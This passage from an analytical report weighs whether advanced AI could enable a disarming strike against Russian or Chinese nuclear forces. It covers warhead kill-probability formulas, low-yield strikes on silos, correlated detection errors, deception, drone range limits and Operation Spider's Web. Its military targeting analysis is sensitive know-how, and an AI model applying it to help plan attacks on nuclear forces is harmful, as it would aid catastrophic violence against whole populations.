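Defence contractors do far more paperwork than these companies to meet government rules, and they pay extra for staff with security clearances, which helps Pimpale's case. An AI system would need clearing only once, and a contractor could then run as many copies as it liked. Pimpale also cites an index by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues, which puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. Exposure shows that AI is relevant to much of the work, but it doesn't show how far prices would fall. A tenfold saving is believable for some components, but there is little evidence for one on whole weapons.

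### Accurate missiles against hardened silos

Some of what Pimpale's argument requires has already happened without advanced AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) calculated the chance that an American warhead would destroy a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch. For land-based missiles, it rose from about 54 per cent in 1985 to 74 per cent in 2017. For submarine-launched missiles, it rose from 9 per cent to 80 per cent over the same period. Their policy brief gives about 90 per cent, probably because it assumes more reliable missiles.

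Analysts usually measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys everything within a distance R and the missile works with probability r, the chance of destroying the target is r × (1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)). New guidance reportedly cut the CEP of the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, from 183 metres to 120. With r at 80 per cent and R at about 233 metres, the formula gives Lieber and Press's figures of 54 per cent with the old guidance and 74 per cent with the new. Halving the CEP again would raise the chance only to 80 per cent, because nearly all the remaining failures would come from missiles that malfunctioned.

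An attacker can make up for malfunctions by sending more warheads, but for decades "fratricide" limited this tactic. The explosion of one warhead can destroy another that arrives within three to five seconds. After six to eight seconds, dust from the explosion starts to form a cloud that can destroy later warheads and takes about 20 minutes to settle. Planners could therefore aim only about two warheads at each silo. Lieber and Press argue that accuracy has largely solved this problem. A warhead that hits destroys the silo, and one whose rocket fails usually doesn't reach the target area, so it raises no dust there. Only a near miss leaves the silo intact and shielded by dust, and near misses have become rare.

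Lieber and Press then modelled an attack on 200 silos. With 1985 missiles and two warheads for each silo, about 42 silos would survive. With modern submarine missiles that worked 90 per cent of the time, the expected number of survivors would fall to roughly zero if the attacker used three warheads for each silo, or used two and could quickly replace missiles that failed early in flight. They also estimate that a new fuse, which adjusts the height of the explosion when a warhead is about to land short or long, roughly triples the number of American submarine warheads that threaten hardened targets.

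An estimate of "roughly zero" surviving missiles still leaves a chance that one survives. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of success and a silo survives only if all three warheads aimed at it fail, each silo has a one in a thousand chance of surviving. Across 200 silos, the chance that at least one survives is about 18 per cent, and a single silo missile can carry up to ten warheads. This calculation assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. Leitenberg (2026), a study of US counterforce capabilities, lists "bias" among the constraints on an attack, along with reliability, fratricide and launch under attack. Bias is an error that pushes every warhead off target in the same direction, so the third may miss for the same reason as the first.

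Lieber and Press say their model leaves out launch on warning, the quality of the attacker's intelligence and the skill of its forces. They offer the results as evidence of a trend, and they are convincing on that point. A state that relies on silos can no longer expect many of them to survive an attack, so it needs to launch early or keep other weapons hidden.

Lieber and Press's evidence about hidden weapons is weaker. They argue that sensors now see more, transmit data faster and can watch a place for months, and that the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines for long periods of the Cold War. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepted the general trend but pointed out that navies keep current data on submarine detection secret, so outsiders can't say how vulnerable submarines are today. He also thought readers might overestimate the danger to mobile launchers. Lieber and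 Press had analysed how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, and conceded in a footnote that the results don't carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

They expect the most powerful countries to keep survivable forces at considerable cost, while weaker ones struggle. By that account, Russia and China should be able to protect their forces. Pimpale adds that a large enough AI lead might put even a great power in the weaker countries' position, because the great power could no longer afford to keep up.

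### A nuclear attack with little fallout

A large nuclear explosion near the ground sucks up soil and debris, which mix with radioactive material and fall downwind. Pimpale cites a 1986 study of a Soviet attack on American silos, which estimated 100,000 to 200,000 deaths from the blasts and between 2.2 and 14.9 million from fallout. A warhead that explodes high enough produces very little fallout, but it must still put enough pressure on the target to break it open. Lieber and Press calculated that for a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, no weapon larger than 0.35 kilotons can do both. For mobile-missile shelters, which are softer, the limit is about 50 kilotons.

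Such small weapons have to land very close to their targets. Lieber and Press estimate that a 0.3-kiloton bomb needs a CEP of 10 to 15 metres, which they thought the new American B61-12 guided bomb could probably achieve. They used Defense Department software to compare two attacks on five imaginary hardened sites in North Korea. Both attacks would have the same chance of destroying each site, more than 95 per cent. Ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level would kill millions of people across the Korean peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs would kill about as many Koreans as a conventional attack, provided the sites were outside cities.

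Pimpale relies on this work when he says that AI-improved guidance could reduce the death toll of a counterforce strike to tens of thousands. This is a large extrapolation from five sites in North Korea to hundreds of silos in Russia or China. The B61-12 has to be dropped from an aircraft, and Pimpale himself doubts that bombers could get far inland against modern air defences. The attacker would therefore need intercontinental or submarine missiles with errors of 10 to 15 metres. The Minuteman III has an error of about 120 metres. Pimpale notes that some shorter-range missiles have reached 50 metres, which is accurate enough for a five-kiloton warhead to destroy a silo. But five kilotons is well over the 0.35-kiloton limit, so that attack would produce fallout, though much less than a traditional one.

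Better guidance depends largely on sensors, signal processing and software, so AI could plausibly help close this gap. It would help less with the attacker's other targets. The 1986 study estimated that attacks on bomber bases would cause 4.2 to 6.7 million immediate deaths, because the bases are often near cities. Smaller weapons would reduce that number too, but an attacker would still be exploding nuclear weapons near many people.

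Leaders also might not attack even if the death toll were lower. Ludvik points out that great powers have considered disarming smaller nuclear states in past crises but have never done it. He attributes their restraint to causes including the target's conventional forces, alliances, norms and geography. Fear of fallout was at most part of the explanation, so other reasons for restraint would remain without it. But past leaders were also unsure that a strike would succeed, and Pimpale's scenario would remove much of that doubt.

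### What a state would add

A private laboratory with the best AI in the world could design a better interceptor, but it couldn't disarm a nuclear power. Much of what it would need to know is secret. According to Lieber and Press, the best commercial satellites in 2017 could make out details about a foot across, while American spy satellites could reportedly make out details smaller than four inches. A spy satellite's image of a missile truck would therefore contain at least nine times as many pixels. To train a model to recognise a submarine by its sound, the laboratory would also need recordings that navies don't sell.

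Governments also hold the test results for their own weapons. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes an American military instruction on how the armed services test nuclear weapon systems. The tests produce the reliability and accuracy figures (r and CEP in the formula above) that planners use to estimate damage. A laboratory would have to guess these figures, as outside analysts do. Pimpale gives secrecy as one reason his assessment is qualitative, and a government with the real figures might find his plan easier or harder than he thinks.

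The state's buying power matters almost as much. A company won't build a factory for 100,000 interceptors unless a buyer commits to purchasing them, and the only plausible buyer is a government. Large orders alone would lower the price of star trackers and similar parts. The government can also pay for years of test flights and find production problems that design work cannot reveal.

Only a state can lawfully field nuclear weapons and order their use. A disarming strike would also need crews, bases, war plans and current intelligence on whether the enemy was on alert. A company could supply software for these without controlling them.

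A government could supply most of this without taking over a laboratory. It could buy the best model, run it on classified networks and give it secret data, as the Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies already allow in part. But ordinary procurement wouldn't keep others from getting the model. If the laboratory sold equally good AI to the rival's engineers, or a spy stole the weights, the rival's missiles would become cheaper too and the cost-exchange ratio might not change. Pimpale expects Russia to depend on openly available models several years behind the best. To keep a similar lead over China, the United States would have to restrict who could use its most capable systems for weapons engineering, perhaps by reserving them for its own contractors. If it also directed what the laboratories built, it would have the national-security project that Aschenbrenner predicts.

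## The case that nuclear deterrence would survive

Pimpale's plan for a disarming strike needs six things to go right together, which is the main reason Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that any such plan would work. Their *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a version of their *Foreign Affairs* article, responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, three technologists who had argued that advanced AI could let one state dominate all its rivals. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI will make nuclear weapons easier to find, but they doubt that it will make a leader confident enough of destroying all of them to launch a strike.

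### Every weapon at once

An attacker would have to hit Russia's or China's silos, mobile launchers and submarines at nearly the same moment, because any weapon not yet hit could be fired back. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that even if the attacker destroyed most of the mobile launchers, the warheads on one surviving submarine would be enough to deny it any meaningful victory.

Destroying every launcher gets harder as the number of launchers grows. Suppose a state has n launchers and an attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. On average, n × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is pⁿ. With 300 launchers and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, about three survive on average, and the attacker has only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the attacker needs about a 99.98 per cent chance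 against each launcher, or one failure in about 5,850. Even against China's 132 intercontinental mobile launchers, a 99 per cent chance against each would give the attacker only about a 27 per cent chance of destroying them all.

The attacker could fire four warheads at each launcher. If each works nine times in ten, all four will fail only once in 10,000 times, and the chance of destroying all 300 launchers rises to 97 per cent. That would take 1,200 warheads, about two-thirds of those the United States has deployed. But extra warheads only make up for ones that malfunction or miss, so they don't help against launchers the attacker hasn't found.

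Finding a launcher once isn't enough either. Its position has to reach whoever controls the weapon, and the weapon then has to reach the launcher, as Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), an article for a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable. If both steps take 20 minutes in total and the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in an area of about 560 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would narrow the search. An attacker that could track launchers continuously and redirect its missiles in flight would avoid the problem, but Horowitz, who was a deputy assistant secretary of defence from 2022 to 2024, thinks counting on this puts a lot of faith in uncertain technology.

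### Errors that many targets share

The 5 per cent figure depends on the failures being independent, and in a real attack many of them would not be. The attacker might use one image-recognition model to look for every launcher. If the rival adopted camouflage that was not in the model's training data, the model might miss dozens of launchers for the same reason.

Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the attacker's method of finding launchers is sound, in which case the attacker has a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each one. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival has learned to defeat the method, which lowers the chance of destroying each launcher to 80 per cent. The average for each launcher is still about 99 per cent, but the chance of destroying all 300 is now 92 per cent. The table compares this case with one in which errors are fully independent and one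 in which a single error saves every launcher.

| How errors occur | Average survivors out of 300 | Chance of no survivors | Typical result if the strike fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3 | 5% | One to six survive |
| Mostly together | 3 | 92% | About 60 survive |
| All together | 3 | 99% | All 300 survive |

Shared errors make a perfect strike more likely and a failed one far worse. This weakens the argument from large numbers, because an attacker with a sound method might destroy everything. The attacker's leader would then have to decide whether to trust the method, while the rival did all it could to make it fail without anyone noticing.

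### An attack nobody can rehearse

Engineers usually come to trust a system by testing it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attack destroys each launcher at least 99.98 per cent of the time, they would need about 17,500 successful trials in a row. The United States usually test-fires only a handful of its Minuteman III missiles a year. Simulations could supply that many trials, but they would all rely on the attacker's guesses about how the enemy hides its weapons, so any error in those guesses would affect every trial.

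Cyberattacks are also hard to rehearse, as Winter-Levy explained to 80,000 Hours. An attacker that tested its malware on a rival's nuclear command network might appear to be starting a war. It could practise on a copy, but states keep these networks secret, so the copy might be wrong. A full attack would combine thousands of steps that its armed forces had never carried out together.

Lalwani asked the interviewer to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubted that he would believe it without question. Even if he did, he would have to order hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear explosions, and if the system were wrong, he would have started a war that destroyed his own country's cities.

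Horowitz gives a reason to worry that a president might believe an AI system too readily. He describes three stages in people's trust of a new technology. Early on, they often expect too much of it and stop checking its answers, a habit known as automation bias. After some disappointments, they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With more experience, their expectations come to match what it can do. In one experiment he cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

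The claim that a president would doubt the intelligence is therefore a prediction about psychology, and leaders have trusted bad intelligence before. In 2002 US intelligence agencies wrongly judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and President George W. Bush went to war the next year. But a president considering an attack on China would have much more reason to ask how the analysts could be mistaken, because China could destroy American cities in return and Iraq could not. Horowitz thinks AI's integration into nuclear forces is too recent for evidence to settle such questions.

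### Better computers and better deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at the American policy research organisation RAND, thinks a leader would be right to doubt the machine. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2025) recalls that General Ronald Fogelman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted in 1996 that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the Earth. That date has passed, and no public evidence suggests that the United States can do this across Russia or China.

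Geist gives two reasons why more sensors and faster computers may not be enough. The first is that some of the data will be false, because enemy agents plant stories and sensors break down. An analyst needs some idea of which reports to ignore, and if that idea is wrong, collecting more reports of the same kind can make the conclusion worse.

Geist's second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. If satellites spot 30 vehicles, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy, there are more than a billion possible combinations. With 300 vehicles, the number of combinations has 91 digits. A good program can avoid checking every combination, but for the hardest problems of this kind, nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Geist concludes that even very powerful computers cannot be relied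 on to reveal everything on a battlefield.

Lin points out two limits to this argument. It concerns the worst cases, which a commander may never meet, and a computer can often find a nearly perfect answer with far less work than a perfect one. A nearly perfect answer would help an army that wanted to destroy most of an enemy's tanks, but it would be less useful for a disarming strike, since an answer that was 99 per cent right would still miss three launchers out of 300. The first limit is more troubling for the defender, which can't assume that its launchers pose a hard problem. Winter-Levy mentioned Geist's argument to 80,000 Hours and said he didn't know whether he would go that far.

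Geist also expects AI to make deception easier. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines" as whole systems of illusion that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this view with the fear that superintelligence could enable a disarming strike. If Geist is right, the advances that help one state search for missiles could also help another hide them.

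The hiding state has an advantage because it knows its own weapons. It can simulate the attack and test decoys, jamming and new routines until it finds something that works. The attacker has to plan without knowing which of these it will face. Lin notes that states have countered new threats in this way many times. When missile defences appeared, missile designers added multiple warheads and devices to confuse the defence, and when radar exposed bombers, air forces jammed it and flew lower. Many countermeasures are also cheap, and some, such as putting nets over a road, don't require the best AI.

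But good deception doesn't always deter. If a state hid 20 launchers so well that the enemy, using its AI, thought it had found every launcher in the country, the enemy might attack, and both states would suffer. Deterrence works better when the enemy knows that some of what it sees is probably false but can't tell which parts. A state therefore has reason to advertise its skill at deception while keeping the details secret.

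### When destroying most of the weapons might be enough

Whether a strike must be nearly perfect depends on how a leader thinks about limited retaliation. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academic specialists see little value in destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. Ten per cent of Russia's deployed warheads is about 180. US governments have long believed instead in damage limitation, the view that reducing the number of American cities lost from 20 to two would be an enormous achievement.

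An AI system that could find most of the enemy's weapons would be most dangerous in a crisis, when each side might fear that the other was about to strike first. A partly successful first strike might leave the enemy able to destroy two cities. In peacetime, a leader would lose no cities by holding back, so such a strike should seem irrational. But a leader who was convinced that the enemy was about to launch might expect to lose 20 cities by waiting, and would see losing two as the better outcome.

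AI might also affect bargaining even if no war is fought. Winter-Levy noted that American threats to escalate become more credible if a rival believes the United States could limit the damage from a war. So AI could give a state more leverage well before AI made a disarming strike possible, though less than if its rival could not retaliate at all.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, though, that military superiority doesn't guarantee obedience. American technology was far ahead of the Taliban's, yet the United States lost after two decades of war. The Taliban had no nuclear weapons, so the war shows that nuclear deterrence isn't the only limit on a powerful state.

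In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy added that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. He said its leaders thought the public would not accept an unprovoked attack and did not want another war. This is some evidence that leaders hold back for moral and political reasons. But the United States had only about 13 bombs in 1947, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, so its restraint doesn't show how a president would act if a strike looked certain to work.

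### If AI moves faster than the countermeasures

Nearly all of these arguments depend on a threatened state having time to respond. Pimpale thinks a large AI lead might take that time away. Winter-Levy agreed with 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on whether AI produces a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. If it does, the rivals' weapons are exposed for a period.

The length of that period depends on three delays: the time the leading state needs to turn a breakthrough into a working capability (F), the time before its rival notices (N), and the time the rival then needs to respond (R). The rival is exposed for N + R − F, if that is positive. For example, suppose a network of ocean sensors takes five years to build. A rival that notices after one year and needs two more to respond will be ready two years early. But if the breakthrough is software that the leader can install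 in six months, a rival that notices after two years and needs another year to respond will be exposed for two and a half years.

Winter-Levy conceded that software advances are more worrying than new hardware. A government might suddenly get much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and other states might not know. They would be much more likely to notice thousands of new interceptors or sensors.

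States don't always adapt quickly. Winter-Levy cited research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green on the 1960s to the 1980s, when the Soviet navy was slow to make its submarines quieter and the US Navy became better at tracking them than most people realise. The US advantage never became great enough for a disarming strike. But the Soviet Union left its submarines exposed for years despite having strong reasons to protect them, which is a reason to be less confident that a rival would respond to an AI breakthrough in time.

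Lalwani said that a fast AI takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, "could really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence. She wants governments to prepare for that possibility even if they think it unlikely. She and Winter-Levy still hold the view in their interview's title, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*, and expect physical limits and slow institutions to get in the attacker's way. Horowitz's article is about AI systems built for particular tasks, not AGI, but he also accepts that the danger would grow if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons all improved faster than most experts assume.

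Some experts have already underestimated AI. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that a machine would be able to do mathematical research by itself in about 45 years. Nine years later, Anthropic's models found the attack on new encryption standards that worried cryptographers. One discovery is only part of a mathematician's job, but few of those researchers can have expected it so soon.

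AI has also started to help build its successors. Dario Amodei has proposed a pause before developers use a new model to build the next one, which suggests that models are of some use for this work. Aschenbrenner forecast that Claude would soon automate 95 per cent of Anthropic's research, but a forecast is much weaker evidence than a measured result, and his fund profits if people believe in rapid progress.

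Even if he is right, research might speed up by much less than 20 times. Suppose that half the time spent developing a new model goes on human work and half on waiting for training runs and experiments to finish. If AI did 95 per cent of the human work instantly, the process would take 52.5 per cent as long as before, so progress would be about 1.9 times as fast. AI could raise that figure by designing experiments that need less computing. The share of work that AI does is therefore a poor measure of acceleration. Better evidence would be a steady fall in the time needed for each equal improvement in ability, along with signs that rivals were not speeding up as much.

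To undermine deterrence, faster AI progress would also have to widen the leader's advantage. Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China by seven months. If China got equally good AI after that delay, it could use it to look for weaknesses in its own forces and to hide those forces better. A short lead would end deterrence only if the United States could find a workable attack, prepare it and carry it out within those months, or if AI began to improve itself so quickly that the lead kept growing.

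### From a breakthrough to a working weapon

Designing something is often the quickest part of producing it. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in two days in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December, after a trial with 30,000 people. Weapons usually take much longer. The US Air Force signed the main development contract for Sentinel, the replacement for the Minuteman III, in 2020 and doesn't expect to field the missile before the early 2030s. It ordered the B-21 bomber in 2015, and the aircraft first flew in 2023.

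Peacetime programmes may overstate the difficulty of AI's task, because governments can move much faster when they are frightened. The US Navy began its Polaris programme in 1956 and, using 1950s computers, sent the first submarine armed with the new missiles on patrol four years later. A government that feared losing an AI race might accept the same cost and risk, and it would have far better engineering tools.

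Even if AI sped up weapon design, much of the work would remain. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years, with four for design and six for testing, factory construction, production and training. If AI makes design ten times faster, the programme still takes 6.4 years. To finish in two, the government would have to complete the other six years of work in about 19 months. AI could help by running factories and replacing some tests with simulations, but engineers would still have to fly the weapon to find faults the simulations missed.

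Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that a state would then have to fit advanced AI into large military bureaucracies and test the whole plan without provoking the attack it was meant to prevent. A rival could cover roads, build decoys and change its launchers' routines in much less time. Pimpale's worry that a poorer state could not keep up is more convincing for expensive responses, such as a new class of submarine.

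New software for satellites and missiles that a state already owns would avoid most of these delays, so it is the most likely source of a sudden threat. Such software might find mobile launchers in existing images or break into a command network. It could do much less against submarines if the attacker had no sensors near them. The danger would therefore be greatest for a country such as North Korea, which relies on mobile launchers and has no dependable force of missile submarines.

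## Small drones against bombers, mobile launchers and silos

Aschenbrenner suggests in Situational Awareness that superintelligence could carry out a disarming strike with millions or billions of autonomous, mouse-sized drones. They would slip into enemy territory, locate its nuclear forces and sabotage them. To succeed, the drones would have to reach the weapons, find them, stay unnoticed, communicate, do enough damage and act everywhere at nearly the same time. AI would help with some of these tasks far more than others.

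### How far a mouse-sized drone can fly

A house mouse weighs about 20 grams. The table gives approximate public figures for some existing small aircraft.

| Aircraft | Weight | Flight time | Range | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBee X-Wing (Harvard research robot) | 0.26 g | Under a second | Negligible | None |
| DelFly Nimble (Dutch research robot) | 29 g | 5 minutes | 1 km | A tiny camera |
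| Black Hornet 3 (military scout helicopter) | 33 g | 25 minutes | 2 km from its operator | Small cameras |
| Attack drone of a type common in Ukraine | A few kg | 10–20 minutes | 10–20 km | 1–3 kg of explosive |
| Puma 3 (military scout aeroplane) | 7 kg | 2.5 hours | Up to 60 km from its operator | Larger cameras |

A simple formula shows why the smallest aircraft don't fly far. A battery-powered aircraft's range is about e × f × η × (L/D) ÷ g, where e is the energy in each kilogram of battery, f is the battery's share of the aircraft's weight, η is the share of energy that the motor and propeller turn into useful thrust, L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio, and g is the strength of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). Total weight doesn't appear because an aircraft half as heavy needs about half the power but also carries half as much battery.

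Small aircraft lose range because most of the other terms get worse. Air is effectively stickier for a tiny wing, so drag rises relative to lift. Tiny motors waste more energy, and the camera and radio leave less of the weight for the battery. For a scout aeroplane of several kilograms, reasonable values are 200 watt-hours per kilogram for e, 0.3 for f, 0.6 for η and 10 for L/D, which give a range of about 130 kilometres. For a 20-gram drone, 150 watt-hours per kilogram for e, 0.3 for f, 0.3 for η and 2 for L/D give about 10 kilometres. At the Black Hornet's speed of about 21 kilometres an hour, that distance would take 27 or 28 minutes, close to its actual flight time.

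Recognising objects on board also takes energy. The 20-gram drone would need about 2 watts to fly, so a processor that drew another 1 watt would cut its flight to about 18 minutes. Better AI could reduce the processor's energy use through more efficient software, and it could help engineers design better wings and motors. But China's silo field near Yumen is more than 1,500 kilometres from the sea, and a battery with twice the energy would take the drone only 20 kilometres.

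These limits are not absolute. A ruby-throated hummingbird weighs about five grams when it sets out across the Gulf of Mexico and flies some 800 kilometres without stopping. It burns fat, which holds around 70 times as much energy per gram as a small drone's battery. A superintelligent designer might match the bird, but nobody has built an engine that small and efficient, and the bird carries no camera, radio or explosive.

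A drone might instead land and recharge from the sun. A solar panel five centimetres square would produce at most half a watt. Given cloud and a poor angle to the sun, one full charge a day would be a good result. At 10 kilometres a day, the drone would take five months to cover 1,500 kilometres. A headwind of 21 kilometres an hour, a moderate breeze, would stop it. If 1 per cent of the drones failed each day, only 22 per cent would arrive.

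The faster way is to have something larger carry them. China has shown an uncrewed aircraft called the Jiu Tian, which weighs 11 tons and can reportedly carry up to 100 small drones more than 4,000 miles, according to The Cipher Brief, a security news site. But the attacker would then have to get 11-ton aircraft past the enemy's air defences, the problem that mouse-sized drones were supposed to avoid.

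### Finding weapons and staying unnoticed

Once the drones had arrived, having many of them would make the search for launchers much easier. A drone whose camera covered a strip 100 metres wide would search about one square kilometre in a 10-kilometre flight. A million of them could search an area nearly twice the size of France on one charge each. AI could recognise launchers in the pictures and divide the search so that the drones didn't cover the same ground.

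Following the launcher would be harder, because at 40 kilometres an hour it is nearly twice as fast as the Black Hornet. A drone might land on the launcher and ride along, but it would then have to transmit its position from a vehicle that guards inspect.

Large numbers also make secrecy harder. Suppose a million drones are hidden in a country, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of being found on a given day. People would find about ten a day, and the chance of finding none on a given day would be about one in 22,000. The authorities might not understand the first one, but within a week they would probably have dozens to examine and good reason to put their nuclear forces on alert. Better camouflage and AI that chose good hiding places would lower the odds of discovery, but those odds would have to be extraordinarily low for the drones to stay hidden for months.

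Communication is another weak point. The Black Hornet's radio link reaches two kilometres, so relaying a message over 1,500 kilometres would take a chain of about 750 drones. Very small devices can reach satellites directly. Scientists have used animal-tracking tags of about five grams to send short messages to a receiver on the International Space Station. But every transmission gives the defender something to detect or jam. *Drones of Mass Destruction*, a War on the Rocks article by the weapons-proliferation researchers Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, describes jamming as a particular weakness of drone swarms, because a swarm depends on messages between its members.

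One benefit of better AI is that drones able to make their own decisions would need to communicate less. But before starting a nuclear war, the attacker's leaders would want to know how many launchers the drones had found, and they couldn't learn this if the drones sent no reports.

### Enough damage at the right moment

A 20-gram drone might carry two grams of explosive. A million such drones would carry two tonnes, about as much as a few large aircraft bombs. A billion would carry 2,000 tonnes, equal to a two-kiloton nuclear weapon but spread over a billion places. At $1,000 each, the billion drones would cost $1 trillion.

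Two grams of explosive in the right place could break a delicate instrument or an exposed cable, and AI could help choose where to put it. AI couldn't make the charge much stronger, because even the best conventional explosives release less than twice as much energy per gram as TNT. So mouse-sized drones could probably do more harm by scouting for larger weapons than by carrying explosives.

An attacker could set its drones to act at the same prearranged time, since an ordinary quartz clock gains or loses only about a second a day. It would be harder to confirm that enough drones were in position by then, and to call them off if they weren't. An attacker that could do neither would be relying on a plan it had made weeks earlier.

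### Operation Spider's Web

Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025, is the best real-world evidence of what small drones can do to nuclear forces. *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, an analysis published within days by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine smuggled 117 small attack drones into Russia and launched them from commercial cargo trucks near the air bases. The drones struck four bases, two of them more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. The operation took over 18 months to plan.

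The trucks carried the drones within range of their targets. Ukrainian operatives then launched them remotely over Russia's own mobile phone network, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*. Both steps depended on Russia not knowing about the plan.

Accounts differ on how autonomous the drones were. CSIS says they located and struck their targets independently, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft by sight. The Cipher Brief says the operation relied heavily on human direction. Both could be right if people flew the drones to the airfields and software guided some of them at the end. President Zelensky said there were as many operators as drones, which suggests each drone had its own pilot. The 117 drones were not a drone swarm by this report's definition, because there is no good evidence that they coordinated with one another.

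The damage is also in dispute.

| Source of the estimate | Damage |
|---|---|
| President Zelensky | 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers damaged or destroyed |
| Ukrainian government sources, reported by CSIS | 41 aircraft hit, at least 13 of them destroyed |
| Ukrainian assessments, reported by Foreign Affairs | 41 aircraft damaged, including at least ten bombers destroyed |
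| Satellite images and videos, reviewed by CSIS | At least 14 aircraft damaged or destroyed, 11 of them bombers, plus an uncertain number at one base |
| Russian defence ministry | Several aircraft caught fire; attacks in three regions repelled |

The images are the most reliable of these sources because outsiders can check them, but they give only a minimum number of aircraft hit. They don't show every kind of damage, and more images were due when CSIS made its count. If the true number was between 14 and 41, Ukraine hit one aircraft for every three to eight drones it sent. That is an excellent result for a raid, but a disarming strike would need a far higher success rate.

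The effect on Russia's nuclear forces was small. Eight of the 11 bombers were Tu-95s, which make up most of Russia's long-range nuclear bomber force. CSIS puts that force at roughly 65 aircraft and says that bombers carry 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads. If all eight were nuclear bombers and their share of those warheads became unusable, Russia would have lost the use of about 72, or 2.5 per cent of the total. The other three were Tu-22M3s, which can carry nuclear weapons but aren't part of that long-range force. Russia no longer makes either type, so the bombers are hard to replace, but their loss hurt its conventional bombing of Ukraine more than its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

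Russia's public response was muted at first. A deputy foreign minister urged the United States and Britain to prevent further escalation, and President Putin told President Trump that Russia would respond. CSIS judged that the attack met the conditions in Russia's doctrine for using nuclear weapons, but found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. Russia had reacted quietly before when Ukraine used its own drones, and more sharply when it believed the West was involved in an attack. After Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia in November 2024, for example, Russia launched a nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile at Ukraine.

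Foreign Affairs argues that the raid matters mainly because Ukraine was willing to attack nuclear bombers despite Russia's threats. The raid is fair evidence of how much such threats achieve in a war already under way, but weaker evidence of how Russia would respond to a disarming strike. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to use after a raid, and Russia still had its submarines and nearly all its missiles. A similar American attack would look like the start of a much worse one.

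### Why silos are harder targets than bombers

A parked bomber is close to an ideal target for a small drone. It is large, stands in the open at a known base, and has a thin metal skin with fuel tanks inside. An airfield also changes little from day to day. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief that such static places are easier for drones to deal with than a moving force.

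Other expensive equipment has the same weaknesses. In early March 2026, Iranian drones attacked Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, drawing attention to the threat to an American missile-defence radar. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* notes that this type of radar sits on a trailer but isn't designed to operate while moving. A radar also can't work well inside a bunker, so there are fewer ways to protect it than a missile.

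A silo shares only one of these weaknesses, its known location. It is designed to survive a nearby nuclear explosion, and a thick door of concrete and steel covers the missile. Lieber and Press found that a 0.3-kiloton nuclear bomb could destroy a hardened site if it landed within about 10 to 15 metres. That bomb releases as much energy as 300 tonnes of TNT, about 100,000 times as much as a three-kilogram drone charge. A drone can place its charge more precisely, which makes up some of the difference but nowhere near all of it.

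Drones might more plausibly be used to delay a missile's launch than to destroy it in its silo. If they damaged equipment on the surface and delayed the launch by an hour, nuclear warheads could destroy the missile in that time. But the drones would have to disable hundreds of sites at once, and the American silos are several kilometres apart, spread across parts of five states. Early damage at a few silos would warn the crews of the rest, and launch on warning would allow those crews to fire their missiles before the warheads arrived.

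### The search for mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are harder for small drones to destroy than bombers, but easier than silos. A drone that could burn a bomber could probably disable a mobile launcher, so the launcher's safety depends mainly on the enemy not knowing where it is. In peacetime most launchers are in their garrisons, which is why Pimpale prefers a surprise attack. After an alert they drive to prepared areas. According to a Russian International Affairs Council article, the areas Russia uses are often forested, which makes the launchers harder to see, even from space, and partly shields them from a nuclear explosion.

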